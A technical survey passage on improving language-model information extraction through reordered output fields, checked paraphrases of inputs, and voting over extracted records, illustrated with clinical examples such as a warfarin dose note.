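Changing the order of the output fields requires no paraphrase, so it cannot lose a fact from the note. It can still change the answer, because each field a language model writes influences the ones after it. In the order drug, dose, frequency, start, the model writes the dose before the start date. If the start date comes first, "Monday" is already in the output when the model writes the dose, which may make it more likely to write 3 mg.

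Changing the order of the output fields can expose errors that come from committing to one field too early. It doesn't help when a record has only one field, or when the model misreads the note in any order. The risks are small and mostly practical. Any worked examples in the prompt need the same new order, and the program must match fields by name, not position. If the prompt asks for a supporting quotation before the answer, the quotation should stay there, because a model that answers first can pick a passage to fit its answer.

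Hellwig, Donhauser and colleagues (2026) ran the fullest test in *Prompting Is All You Need*. Their task was aspect-based sentiment analysis, which extracts opinions from reviews. From "The wine list is excellent, but the service was slow", the system should return one record for the wine list and one for the service. Each record has up to four elements: the thing discussed, its category, the opinion word, and whether the opinion is positive, negative or neutral. An easier version leaves out the opinion word.

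The method, LLM-MvP, adapts the earlier *MvP*. That system fine-tuned a small model on about a thousand labelled sentences, used the training data to choose the most promising orders, and kept records that appeared in at least half of the outputs. Jun and Lee (2025) later trained a model to predict how many orders each sentence needs. LLM-MvP does without training:

1. It prompts the model once for every possible order, which means 6 calls for three elements and 24 for four.
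2. It measures the model's confidence in each output by the average entropy, given below.
3. It keeps the five outputs with the lowest entropy.
4. It returns every record that appears in more than half of those five, so in at least three.

$$\bar{H}(y) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} P(y_t = v)\,\log P(y_t = v)$$

$T$ is the length of the output in tokens (words or pieces of words), and $P(y_t = v)$ is the probability the model gives token $v$ at position $t$. Entropy is low when the model puts nearly all the probability on one token. A grammar also restricts the output so that the thing discussed and the opinion word must come from the review.

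Hellwig and colleagues used Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters, with 0, 10, 50 or 100 worked examples in the prompt. The five datasets each had between 387 and 587 test sentences, and a record counted as correct only if every element matched exactly. The comparison was with one fixed order and with resampling, which here meant five runs in that order at a temperature of 0.8. The F1 scores below are averages over the four numbers of examples:

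| Dataset | Three elements: one order | Resampling | LLM-MvP | Four elements: one order | Resampling | LLM-MvP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants 2015 | 56.9 | 57.8 | 60.7 | 41.2 | 42.5 | 45.7 |
| Restaurants 2016 | 63.6 | 64.3 | 66.7 | 47.5 | 49.9 | 52.6 |
| Airlines | 57.8 | 58.9 | 60.0 | 45.0 | 47.2 | 49.4 |
| Online courses | 37.5 | 38.4 | 39.8 | 21.0 | 23.0 | 22.8 |
| Hotels | 56.4 | 57.8 | 59.3 | 40.1 | 42.2 | 45.6 |
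| Mean | 54.4 | 55.4 | 57.3 | 39.0 | 41.0 | 43.2 |

None of the differences between methods was statistically significant. However, the test was not very sensitive, because it treated the five datasets as five separate observations of each method, and the datasets differ from one another far more than the methods do. LLM-MvP beat the fixed order in all 40 combinations of task, dataset and number of examples, which suggests a real gain of a few points. Its lead over resampling is less certain, since resampling scored higher in six of the 40. gpt-oss-120B, a reasoning model, often did better than LLM-MvP when the prompt had no examples but mostly did worse when it had some.

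Most of the improvement came from returning the single most confident output, which averaged 56.3 on three elements and 41.5 on four. That is about two thirds of the gain over the fixed order on three elements and three fifths on four. The vote added the remaining one to two points. A plain vote over all the orders, ignoring confidence, reached 57.1 and 44.3, and it can be used when a provider does not reveal token probabilities.

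The output order mattered most when the prompt had no examples. On the airline reviews with three elements, F1 ranged from 28.1 to 45.1 depending on the order, compared with 67.1 to 68.9 when the prompt had 100 examples. Adding examples may therefore reduce this variation with fewer resources than voting.

The extra calls cost the following per sentence, with 100 examples in the prompt:

| | One order | Resampling | LLM-MvP |
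|---|---|---|---|
| Three elements | 10 mWh, 0.06 s | 29 mWh, 0.17 s | 64 mWh, 0.39 s |
| Four elements | 14 mWh, 0.09 s | 40 mWh, 0.24 s | 353 mWh, 2.12 s |

These figures depend on caching, which computes the shared opening of the prompt once and reuses it. Without caching, even a single order took 417 mWh on three elements and 516 mWh on four. Caching saves energy here because a long block of examples precedes a short sentence. It would save less with a short instruction followed by a long hospital note, because less of the prompt would be shared between documents.

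The number of orders also grows quickly with the number of fields. The warfarin record has four fields and 24 orders, but a record with ten fields has more than 3.6 million, so only a sample of them can be run. To save calls, Hellwig and colleagues tried running all the orders on only the quarter of sentences where the model was least confident. When the task was to extract four elements, this gave about a quarter of the full gain, roughly what a random quarter of the sentences might have given. With three elements, it gave about 40%.

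Fine-tuning is a better option for a team with plenty of labelled data. Gemma 4 fine-tuned on about a thousand or more labelled sentences scored roughly 2 to 7 points higher than LLM-MvP with 100 examples, and needed only one call per sentence. Hellwig and colleagues suggest also using reordering for named entity recognition and relation extraction, but they tested it only on extracting opinions from reviews.

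### Which part to vary

| Situation | Part to vary | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| The record must point to the exact passage | Instruction, question or output order | Each view must keep the same field definitions |
| One field is unstable | The question for that field | A change of scope, such as "today" for "current" |
| The system misses items from a list | Narrower questions, with pooled answers and no vote | False positives |
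| The record has three or four linked fields | Output order | 6 or 24 calls if every order runs |
| Short sentences with awkward syntax | Source text, with the original kept as a view | Lost names, doses, dates and negations |
| Long documents | Instruction, question or output order | Whole-document rewrites can drop most of the facts |

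## Writing the rewrites and checking that the meaning survives

For extraction, a rewrite keeps the meaning if a careful reader would fill every requested field the same way from either text. A rewrite of a hospital note can leave out the colour of a tablet if no field records it, but it can't drop the word "possible" if there is a field for certainty. The rewrite may be easier to read than the original, but it must not resolve anything the original leaves unclear. If it gives a time for a dose change and the original doesn't, the reader will fill a field that should be empty.

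This is a much stricter standard than general similarity. In the standard sentence similarity datasets, annotators rate pairs from 0 to 5, where 5 means complete equivalence. Michail, Clematide and Opitz (2024), in *PARAPHRASUS*, had two people judge 338 pairs rated between 4 and 5, and only 109 were true paraphrases.

An invented sentence shows how little it takes to spoil a record:

> After the fall, Dr Khan referred the patient to Dr Lopez; the scan shows no fracture but a possible 4 mm bleed.

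The record has fields for the referring doctor, the receiving doctor, the fracture, the bleed (yes, no or possible), the size of the bleed, and whether the referral came before or after the fall. The last column of the table gives the word overlap, which is the number of distinct words the two texts share divided by the number of distinct words that occur in either.

| What changed | Rewrite | Word overlap |
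|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Dr Khan sent the patient to Dr Lopez following the fall. There is no fracture on the scan, though there may be a 4 mm bleed. | 52% |
| A number | After the fall, Dr Khan referred the patient to Dr Lopez; the scan shows no fracture but a possible 4 cm bleed. | 90% |
| A negation | After the fall, Dr Khan referred the patient to Dr Lopez; the scan shows a fracture and a possible 4 mm bleed. | 85% |
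| The certainty | After the fall, Dr Khan referred the patient to Dr Lopez; the scan shows no fracture but a 4 mm bleed. | 95% |
| The time relation | Before the fall, Dr Khan referred the patient to Dr Lopez; the scan shows no fracture but a possible 4 mm bleed. | 90% |
| Who did what to whom | After the fall, Dr Lopez referred the patient to Dr Khan; the scan shows no fracture but a possible 4 mm bleed. | 100% |

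The only correct rewrite has the lowest overlap with the original, and the one that swaps the doctors has exactly the same words.

### The steps

A sensible procedure runs the cheap checks first, so that the expensive ones have fewer rewrites to deal with.

| Step | What it catches or prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the rewrites with names, numbers and dates protected | Most changes to the protected terms | Changes to the words around them |
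| 2. Discard duplicates and broken output | A wording that would get two votes | Any change of meaning |
| 3. Compare numbers, units, dates and names exactly | "4 cm" for "4 mm", a missing name | Negation, certainty, time relations, swapped roles |
| 4. Test entailment in both directions | Claims that the rewrite adds or loses | Some hedged or reported claims, context from earlier sentences |
| 5. Ask a second model what differs | Many changes that involve no name or number | Small factual changes |
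| 6. Have a person read a sample | Any kind of change | Rare errors outside the sample |

How much checking the rewrites need depends on which part of the prompt is paraphrased. If it is the instruction or the question, the same few rewrites can be used for every document, and a person can read them all beforehand. Rewrites of the source text are new for every document, so most of the checking has to be automatic.

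Step 3 needs to allow different ways of writing the same value. A plain string comparison would reject a rewrite that correctly replaces "3 mg" with "three milligrams". The check also wrongly accepts "reduced by 3 mg" in place of "reduced to 3 mg", because the number is the same.

### Protecting names and numbers

*Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) points out that models asked to rephrase a sentence while preserving its meaning sometimes invent details. The prompt should therefore list what must stay. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models make decisions, told the rewriting model to keep the numbers, the exposure time, the physical state of things and the order of the options, and not to add hazards or conclusions. The prompt in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) limits the change in length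 to about 20% and tells the model not to follow instructions inside the text, which is a sensible precaution if a document might contain hostile text.

The operator can protect names, numbers and dates more strongly by tagging them in the text and telling the model not to change them, or by replacing them with placeholders such as [DOSE1] and restoring the originals afterwards. *PANER* tried generic and specific placeholders and found that specific ones, such as one for a person and one for a place, gave the model more useful context.

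Placeholders don't protect the relations between terms. If a rewrite of the warfarin note swaps [DOSE1] and [DOSE2], the old dose becomes the new one. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* prevents that swap by requiring all placeholders to stay in their original order. But the same rule excludes a rewrite that mentions the new dose first, which may be exactly what helps when an extractor tends to take the first number.

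*PANER* used paraphrasing to produce training data, and its prompt is too loose for voting. The prompt allows the model to add contextual details, and one of its examples changes a visit "on Tuesday" to "last Tuesday". That is harmless when teaching a model which words are names, but it could change a date field. Asking for three or more rewrites per sentence often led to repetition, changes in meaning, broken JSON or the wrong number of tags, so *PANER* used two. The rewriting model was Llama 3.3 70B, and a current model can probably write more before these problems appear.

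Protecting terms also requires knowing which terms to protect. In training data, annotators have already marked the names. In a new document, a program can find numbers and dates by their patterns and drug names by checking a list, but finding everything that belongs in the record is the extraction task itself.

### How well the names survive

The best measurement of this comes from Pierre, Nishiyama and colleagues in *Persona-Driven Data Augmentation for Disease Name Recognition* (a JMIR journal, 2026). They had GPT-4o rephrase whole medical documents in the style of ten people, from a cardiologist to a patient who blogs about chronic illness. Every disease, sign and symptom was tagged, and they instructed the model not to change the tagged words. They used the rewrites as extra training data for a small named entity recogniser.

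In 729 documents about rare diseases, GPT-4o altered between 0.79% and 1.60% of 9,134 tagged names, depending on the persona. In 593 abstracts from the medical literature, it altered between 0.21% and 0.42% of 5,246 names. The examples are mostly harmless. The model changed "eyes to become red" to "redness of the eyes", added a hyphen to the name of a disease, and corrected the misspelling "deficienty".

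These rates are low, but a document contains many names. The rare-disease rewrites had between 72 and 146 alterations per persona. If each alteration were in a different document, a tenth to a fifth of the documents would contain one.

The true figure could well be higher, because Pierre and colleagues counted an alteration only if the new name still resembled the old one, with a string similarity between 0.70 and 0.99. They would not have counted a rewrite that replaced "rash" with "skin eruption". Some rewrites also left out repeated mentions of the same name. No clinician reviewed the texts. The tags do not protect the words outside them, such as the "no" before a tagged "fracture". The only check on those words is a pair of automatic scores that compare each whole rewrite with its original, one for closeness in meaning and one for shared wording, and losing a single word hardly changes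 such an average.

An altered name also matters more in a vote than it did in this study. Pierre and colleagues took their training labels from the tags in the rewritten text, so a rephrased name still had a correct label. This let them use loose rewrites, and on the rare-disease corpus the least faithful group of personas gave the best recogniser, with an F1 of 73.4 against 71.2 without rewrites. In a vote, the system compares the name from the rewrite with the names from the other views, so an altered name either wastes the rewrite's vote or adds a vote for a wrong answer.

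### Why a high similarity score can hide a lost negation

Many systems check a rewrite by comparing its embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes to represent a text, with the embedding of the original. They accept the rewrite if the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings is above a threshold. *PANER* uses cosine similarity to check that the relations between names survive.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a check of this kind from a working system. The check was meant to catch rewrites that no longer gave the same instruction, and it flagged any rewrite whose cosine similarity to the original was below 0.60. Frias tested it on 56 rewrites that had changed the meaning, and it accepted all of them. One changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and had a cosine similarity of 0.96.

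A higher threshold would not have helped. The broken rewrites scored between 0.832 and 0.9997, and 15 faithful ones scored between 0.869 and 0.993. Even with the threshold tuned on the test data, the check did little better than chance.

The reason is that negating a sentence adds or swaps a word and keeps the rest, whereas a faithful paraphrase replaces most of the words, as in the table of rewrites above. In the corpora that Frias built, a natural reversal had a word overlap of about 72% with the original, and a full restatement about 6%. The embedding depends on both wording and meaning, and wording usually has the larger effect when the two conflict.

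Two other kinds of change were harder to detect than negation. On separately written test sentences, a faithful rewrite scored closer to the original than a negated one in about 44% of comparisons. This fell to about 13% when the unfaithful rewrite weakened "must" to "should", and to 7% when it changed a quantity or unit. A changed dose is therefore among the errors this check is least likely to find.

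The corpora were small, a single annotator labelled them, and only one of the systems was in real use. But a different embedding model shows the same effect. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares a sentence saying that funding "may be available" with two variants. The variant with "may very well be available" has a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the original, and the negated variant has a higher one, 0.98.

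Embeddings do contain some information about negation. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that had the same word overlap with the original, the two best embedding models ranked the paraphrase closer to the original in 79% to 90% of comparisons. In practice, though, overlap varies between rewrites. Frias fitted a correction for overlap on the matched sentences and tested it on two other collections. Its balanced accuracy was 75% on the project's own test sentences and 53% on sentences from a separate writing session, compared with 50% for guessing.

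### Entailment in both directions

A text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Small models for natural language inference classify pairs of texts as entailment, contradiction or neither. For an original $x$ and a rewrite $x'$, the check requires

$$x \Rightarrow x' \quad \text{and} \quad x' \Rightarrow x$$

A rewrite has added nothing if the original entails it, and has lost nothing if it entails the original. Both tests are needed because a rewrite that leaves out the size of the bleed, for example, still follows from the original but doesn't entail it. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* accepts a rewrite only if it passes both tests, and *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* also requires a model judge to approve it.

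This test is right in logic, but the models that carry it out make mistakes on the distinctions that extraction needs. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) found that an inference model treated accusations and reported speech as fact. The model also inferred that cold weather came when the sentence said only that a man anticipated it on a trip, and it gave high scores to sentences that merely shared words with the original. Similar errors in a hospital note would turn a suspected diagnosis into a confirmed one, or a planned dose into one that was given.

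Missing context also makes entailment hard to check. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) tested single sentences and got too few entailments, because a sentence such as "it was not implemented until 1998" leaves "it" undefined. Adding the surrounding text often pushed the input over the model's 512-token limit. The check therefore works best when both versions are short and self-contained.

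Frias also tried an inference model in place of cosine similarity. It did well on the first set of sentences (an area under the curve of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance) but performed close to chance on the second (0.53, with an interval from 0.36 to 0.71). A large language model can perform the same test from a prompt and should cope better with hedges and long passages, but its usefulness depends on how well language models judge paraphrases.

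### A second model as judge

The wording of the question to the judge makes a large difference. Michail and colleagues asked Llama 3, with eight billion parameters, about thousands of sentence pairs, and varied only the description of what it should look for:

| The judge decides whether the sentences are | Non-paraphrases accepted | Paraphrases rejected |
|---|---|---|
| "paraphrases" | 9.3% | 11.8% |
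| "semantically equivalent" | 1.2% | 41.0% |
| "expressing the same content" | 1.6% | 36.4% |

So the judge is brittle too. The strict wording is better for a vote because rejecting a good rewrite requires just one more call to the rewriting model, while accepting a bad one can put a wrong value into the record.

Most of the non-paraphrases in that table were easy to spot because the sentences plainly differed in meaning. Pairs with swapped words are much harder to judge. In one large collection of such pairs, 44% are true paraphrases, but Llama 3 accepted 79% when asked about "paraphrases" and 59% when asked about "semantically equivalent" sentences. It must therefore have accepted more than 60% of the false pairs with the first wording and more than 25% with the second. Elsewhere, it rejected "The disaster saddened the girl" as a paraphrase of its passive version.

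Llama 3 8B is an old and small model, but larger ones have the same weakness to some degree. Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues (2025), in *SPARTA*, labelled 310 rewrites of image queries by hand and compared the labels with the verdicts of two judges. Precision here is the share of accepted rewrites that people also considered valid:

| Judge and method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, simple prompt | 48% | 96% |
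| Qwen3-32B, detailed prompt with examples | 53% | 95% |
| Qwen3-32B, detailed prompt and two filters | 67% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, simple prompt | 63% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, simple prompt and two filters | 80% | 60% |

The judges accepted some rewrites that were more like riddles, such as one that described the sauce on a plate as the part that was neither the main ingredient nor the garnish. The filters rejected rewrites with a low cosine similarity to the original, which is a reasonable use of embeddings because a riddle strays far from the original wording. They also rejected rewrites that changed capital letters or final punctuation. The human labels counted these changes as errors, but most extraction systems can ignore them. Zinkovich and colleagues chose Qwen3 with the detailed prompt and filters because it best balanced precision and recall, but precision matters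 more than recall for voting. The rewrites came from attempts to mislead an image model, so fewer ordinary rewrites should be bad.

Requiring two judges to agree gives better precision, with a similar loss of correct rewrites. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) compared two judges' verdicts on edited restaurant reviews with human labels. Together the judges rejected 84% of the failed edits, and 94% of the edits they accepted were correct, but they also rejected half of the correct ones. When the researchers planted small factual changes, between 52% and 88% still passed. The acceptance rule deliberately allowed minor changes of meaning, and some of the planted ones were trivial. However, a judge that has no list of the fields to extract can treat a changed dose or date as equally minor.

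A single score for overall equivalence has the same problem. In *AgentRobustBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 rated rewrites from 1 to 5, where 2 or lower meant a changed or broken intent. One rewrite replaced "standard deviation" with "variance measure", which is a different quantity (a standard deviation of 4 means a variance of 16). No rewrite of that type scored 2 or lower.

It is better to ask the judge about specific faults. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) uses a prompt with separate questions on whether the facts are identical, whether the scope is broader or narrower, and whether an edit has removed a condition or a hedge. *German4All* (2025) used similar questions, and the judge's verdicts on added information correlated with the hallucinations that people had marked. For extraction, the natural questions are about the fields, such as whether the rewrite gives the same dose, start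 date and degree of certainty.

The judge should also be a different model from the rewriter, because a model might approve its own misreadings. *PTEB* (2025) used one model to write and judge its paraphrases, then checked the ratings with judges from other model families, which also scored the paraphrases highly. A second judge made more difference for the arithmetic paraphrases that Faghih and colleagues tested.

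The judge has to compare the original and the rewrite without knowing what the extractor returned for either. If rewrites were discarded whenever their extracted record differed from the original's, the vote would always return the original's record and could never correct an error. For example, if the extractor misread the original warfarin note as 5 mg, this filter would discard every rewrite that led to the correct 3 mg, and the vote would be unanimous for the wrong dose.

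### Reading a sample

Reviewers need a precise list of what counts as a change. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) instructs native speakers to reject a paraphrase for a flipped negation, a changed number or name, a relevant change of tense, a different modality, a reversed comparison, or a swapped subject and object, but not for differences in word order or style. Even careful reviewers disagree; the two annotators who worked for Michail and colleagues initially gave different verdicts on 56 of the 338 pairs. Reviewers could instead fill in the record from the paraphrase alone and then compare it with one from the original, which would probably give clearer results than a general verdict.

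Finding no errors in a small sample of rewrites is weaker evidence than it looks. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, two judges from different companies checked 285 rewritten questions, and 262 passed. The researchers then read 50 of those and found no changes in meaning. If 6% of the 262 had changed the meaning, a sample of 50 would still have contained none of them about one time in twenty. At 3%, this would have happened about one time in five.

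The automatic checks themselves need testing, and planting errors is an easy way to do it. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) planted 80 known edits, such as changing "some streams" to "all streams", before giving the texts to its judges. A hospital could alter doses, negations and dates in its own notes and count how many of the changes each check finds.

### Whether better rewrites give better answers

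Kamoda and colleagues provided the first evidence by pooling the answers to thirty versions of each factual question. They tested seven models on 12,500 facts. Accuracy rose for three models (T5-Small, T5-3B and T0_3B) and fell for the other four, including the largest, T5-11B. However, pooling made the models less overconfident in wrong answers.

Kamoda and colleagues read the failures and found that bad rewrites were the main cause. Replacing words with supposed synonyms had produced questions such as "Accordingly is Hans-Georg Gadamer buried?". One relation, "follows", went wrong particularly often because it covers numbers, months and sporting events. They then removed that relation and had GPT-3 write the rewrites. Pooling now helped T5-Large as well as T5-Small and T5-3B, but it still made T5-11B worse. The improvement supports their explanation, although they made both changes at once,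 and the result for T5-11B suggests that bad rewrites were not the only problem.

All of those models are old. Guo, Zhao and Yoshinaga, in *Rephrasing to Remember* (2026), tested a related method, SELF-COLLAB, on five sizes of Qwen3. The model writes up to two rewrites of a question, and a program drops duplicates and badly formed output. The system doesn't hold a vote on finished answers. At each step $t$ it computes the probabilities of the next token for all $K$ versions and averages them:

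$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_t^{k}$$

The method then adds the most probable token to every version and repeats the process until the answer is complete. This produces one answer from all the versions, so there are no separate answers to match. But the method needs access to token probabilities, and it doesn't produce a vote count.

The table gives percent accuracy on 200 questions from each benchmark, first with the original question alone and then with SELF-COLLAB. HotpotQA requires the model to combine several facts, and MyriadLAMA tests recall of single facts. Both test the model's memory and involve no source text.

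| Model | HotpotQA, no examples | HotpotQA, five examples | MyriadLAMA, no examples | MyriadLAMA, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.0 → 7.5 | 10.5 → 13.0 | 1.0 → 0.0 | 27.0 → 12.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.0 → 8.5 | 11.0 → 22.0 | 0.5 → 5.5 | 36.5 → 31.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.5 → 16.5 | 16.0 → 28.0 | 14.0 → 24.5 | 36.0 → 37.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.5 → 18.5 | 23.0 → 34.5 | 25.5 → 30.5 | 39.0 → 38.5 |
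| Qwen3-14B | 10.5 → 24.5 | 33.5 → 39.5 | 23.5 → 28.0 | 36.5 → 46.0 |

Accuracy rose in 16 of the 20 comparisons. With only 200 questions in each, a difference of a few points may be due to chance. The large gains on HotpotQA when the models had no examples may come partly from answer format, since the scoring requires an exact match and the models did much better when given examples of short answers.

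The clear losses are on MyriadLAMA with five examples, where the smallest model lost more than half its accuracy. Guo and colleagues found meaningless strings and copies of the examples in the rewrites from this model and the 1.7B model. This fits the smallest model's scores, since its rewrites on their own averaged 15.3%, against 27.0% for the original question. It fits the 1.7B model's scores less well, since those rewrites averaged 35.9%, close to the original question's 36.5%, and combining them still lowered accuracy to 31.0%.

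To study quality more closely, Guo and colleagues used the ready-made paraphrases that come with MyriadLAMA. They drew sets of five, counted how many of the five led to the right answer when used alone, and measured how often the combined answer was right:

| Paraphrases in the set that work alone | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4% | 21% | 67% | 80% | 91% | 100% |
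| Qwen3-1.7B | 4% | 21% | 54% | 80% | 93% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | 5% | 36% | 58% | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4% | 23% | 54% | 91% | 99% | 100% |

One bad paraphrase among five does little harm. Even two good ones are enough for the vote to pick the right answer more often than not, presumably because the wrong answers differ from one another.

Guo and colleagues conclude that the quality of paraphrases matters more than their number or diversity, but they define a good paraphrase as one that yields the right answer, not one that keeps the meaning. By that definition, "Where's Hans-Georg Gadamer buried?" is a bad paraphrase in the experiment by Kamoda and colleagues, because it led to the wrong town even though it kept the meaning. It is not surprising that combining mostly right answers gives a mostly right result, and the finding can't help anyone choose rewrites for a new document, where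 the right answer is unknown. The case for checking meaning rests more on the failures that Kamoda and colleagues traced to distorted questions, and on the fact that if a rewrite changes a dose, a model that reads it correctly will still extract the wrong dose.

The other two analyses are easier to apply. Accuracy improved when the number of paraphrases rose from one to a few, but adding more, up to eight, helped little. Sets with more varied vocabulary and sentence structure did better than uniform ones, though the benefit levelled off among the most varied sets. Variety is not useful in itself, since spelling noise produces more disagreement between views than paraphrasing does but improves the answers less.

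Strict checks tend to favour rewrites that stay close to the original, which add the least to the vote. The solution is to write more rewrites than the vote needs, check them all, and keep the passing ones that differ most in wording from the original and from each other. Word overlap or embedding similarity is good enough for measuring that difference, because the checks have already confirmed that the meaning survives.

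## Combining the extracted answers into one result

Extraction output is harder to vote on than multiple-choice answers. Answers extracted from different versions of the input can contain different numbers of items, or copy slightly different spans of text for the same fact. Related fields must also stay together, so a correct dose paired with the wrong drug is an error.

Counting votes for whole outputs works badly. *ReWiSe*, by Albert-Roulhac and Zouaq, gives the example of a model that answers four times, from memory, which countries border the United States. It returns "Canada, Mexico", "Mexico", "Canada" and "Canada, Panama". Each list occurs only once, so none wins. Counting each country separately gives Canada three votes, Mexico two and Panama one, and a threshold of two votes then selects the correct pair.

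Zubillaga, Sainz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do not be greedy, THINK TWICE* that with longer outputs, the most frequent answer is often an empty one. This happens because empty outputs are all identical, while two outputs that each list six events rarely match in every detail.

### Bringing values to a common form

The first step is to bring each value to a common form. Suppose someone wrote the warfarin note on Friday 6 March 2026:

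| Field | Values from the views | Common form | Values to keep apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | "Monday", "from Monday", "9 March 2026" | 2026-03-09 | "03/04/2026", if the day and month could be either way round |
| Dose | "3 mg", "3mg", "0.003 g" | 3 mg | "3 mcg", or "3" with no unit |
| Drug | "warfarin", "Warfarin", "Coumadin" | warfarin | Similar names for different drugs, such as hydralazine and hydroxyzine |
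| Doctor | "Dr Khan", "Dr. Khan" | Dr Khan | Two doctors called Khan in the same note |

Leaving variants of a correct value unmerged splits its votes, but merging too much can give a wrong value votes that belong to another. Storing the original text beside the common form lets a reviewer undo a bad merge.

Ordinary code should do the arithmetic. *KohakuRAG* (Yeh, Ku and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,583 answers to technical questions about a set of documents and found errors in about a quarter of them. Unit conversion caused only 1.6% of the errors, but rounding and calculation caused 13.3%. A model that copies "0.003 g" exactly and leaves the conversion to a program avoids both kinds of error.

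For measured quantities, the program can treat nearly equal numbers as the same, or take the median. Albert-Roulhac and Zouaq used the median for the areas of places and the capacities of stadiums. Using the median is risky for a dose. If two views return 3 mg and two return 5 mg, the median is 4 mg, which no view returned.

Names are the hardest answers to merge. In *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (Chen and Fleming, 2026), models listed the sensors and actuators in 100 patents, where "front radar" and "obstacle detection sensor" might refer to the same device. A model given two names in isolation usually classified them as different unless they were almost identical. Asking whether the names referred to the same component in that document worked much better, though not perfectly. Chen and Fleming found merging names harder than deciding whether a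 candidate was a valid answer.

### Tracing values to the source text

The program then searches the original document for each value so that a reviewer can check the record against the passage containing it. The search can also expose a value that a paraphrase introduced.

In Zhao and Wang's method for plant-breeding texts, each output contains the text of a name, its type and its occurrence number, such as the second appearance of "millet", because models are unreliable at giving character positions. The program looks for an exact match. If it finds none, it ignores capitals, then differences in spacing, then punctuation.

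Zhao and Wang save work by tracing only the items that survive the vote. They can leave tracing until after the vote because every output comes from the same document. If the views are rewrites of the source text, the second "5 mg" in one view may be the first in another, so the program should trace values to the original before comparing them.

An extracted name can be correct even if its position in the text is wrong. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Agreement*, located biomedical names extracted by GPT-5.5 by searching the text for the exact string. The position matched the human annotation for 78% of the names they could compare. Some of the mismatches were probably names that occur several times.

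A looser search can tolerate small copying errors. *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), a system for marking false statements in model output, accepts a match between two spans $s$ and $g$ if

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Lev}(s, g)}{\max(|s|, |g|)} \ge 0.9$$

Here $\mathrm{Lev}$ is the minimum number of single-character edits that turn one span into the other, and $|s|$ is the length of span $s$. This score is reasonable for a long name with a missing letter. But "warfarin 15 mg daily" and "warfarin 16 mg daily" score 0.95, so numbers still need an exact match.

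A search can fail even when the model did not invent the value, because the paraphrase may have changed the wording or because a field such as certainty may have no single supporting passage. One option is then to give the model the original document and the proposed record in another call and ask it for the supporting sentence.

### Matching records across views

Before counting votes for a record, the program has to match that record across the outputs for different versions of the input. Matching by list position is unreliable, because if one output omits the first drug in a list, every later drug moves up. *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of extraction into complex forms, illustrates the problem in scoring. On sports results, 90% of the outputs were valid JSON, but only 12.5% of the fields passed, because the scoring of lists penalised structural differences even where most of the values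 were right.

It is better to match records on the fields that identify them. For a medication list, this might be the drug name, or the drug name and start date if the same drug appears at two doses. Fields with copied text need looser matching. *Automated Extraction of Protocol State Machines from 3GPP Specifications* (2025) combines records from several models, each with a starting state, an action, a condition and a next state. Two records match only if their states are identical, but the program compares their actions and conditions by the words they cover.

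When no field identifies a record, the program can pair the records from two views so that the total similarity is as high as possible. The Hungarian algorithm does this efficiently. *STAR-OPD* (2026) uses it to score opinions extracted from reviews. It measures similarity by how many of three fields agree (the target, the aspect and the sentiment) and leaves out the copied opinion phrase, since small differences in where the phrase begins or ends could change the pairing. The algorithm pairs only two lists at a time, so with five views, the program could pair each list with the one from the original wording and start a new group for any record that has no partner.

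Groups can also grow too large. *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar* (2026) tested language models that decide whether each record in turn belongs to an existing group. A group with several variants offers more chances of a false match. The most effective remedy was a single, stricter threshold for admitting records, chosen on labelled data.

Matching also has to allow for records whose values are correct but which are in the wrong place. In *Right Values, Wrong Places*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models 48 complete records and asked them only to arrange the records in nested JSON, such as pupils within classes within schools. In the main test, Gemma 4 12B kept 97.2% of the values but put only 53.4% in the right place. Of the misplaced values that Zhang and colleagues could trace, 98.6% had moved with the rest of their record.

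In a hospital list, that would mean a correct drug, dose and frequency under the wrong patient, so the program must also match the patient's identifier. Writing each record as a separate entry with its full path (school, class, pupil) raised Gemma's share of correctly placed values from 68% to 98% on new data. This barely helped Qwen3.5-9B, which needed the input records sorted into the order of the output. With both changes, three small models arranged every new test case correctly.

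### Voting by field or by record

Once the records match, the program can vote on each field separately or on the whole record. Suppose three views disagree about one prescription:

| View | Drug | Dose | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | aspirin | 100 mg | daily |
| 2 | aspirin | 75 mg | twice daily |
| 3 | clopidogrel | 100 mg | twice daily |
| Vote by field | aspirin | 100 mg | twice daily |

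Each winning value has two votes out of three, but no view returned all the winning values together. The combined record amounts to 200 mg of aspirin a day, more than in either of the views that returned aspirin. Checking the fields in pairs would not reveal the problem, because every pair in the combined record occurs in one of the views.

This is a known problem in voting theory, where it is called the multiple election paradox. Grandi (2014), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, also shows how a vote by field can break a rule that every voter obeyed. Suppose a record must carry a warning if the patient takes both warfarin and aspirin:

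| View | Warfarin | Aspirin | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Vote by field | yes | yes | no |

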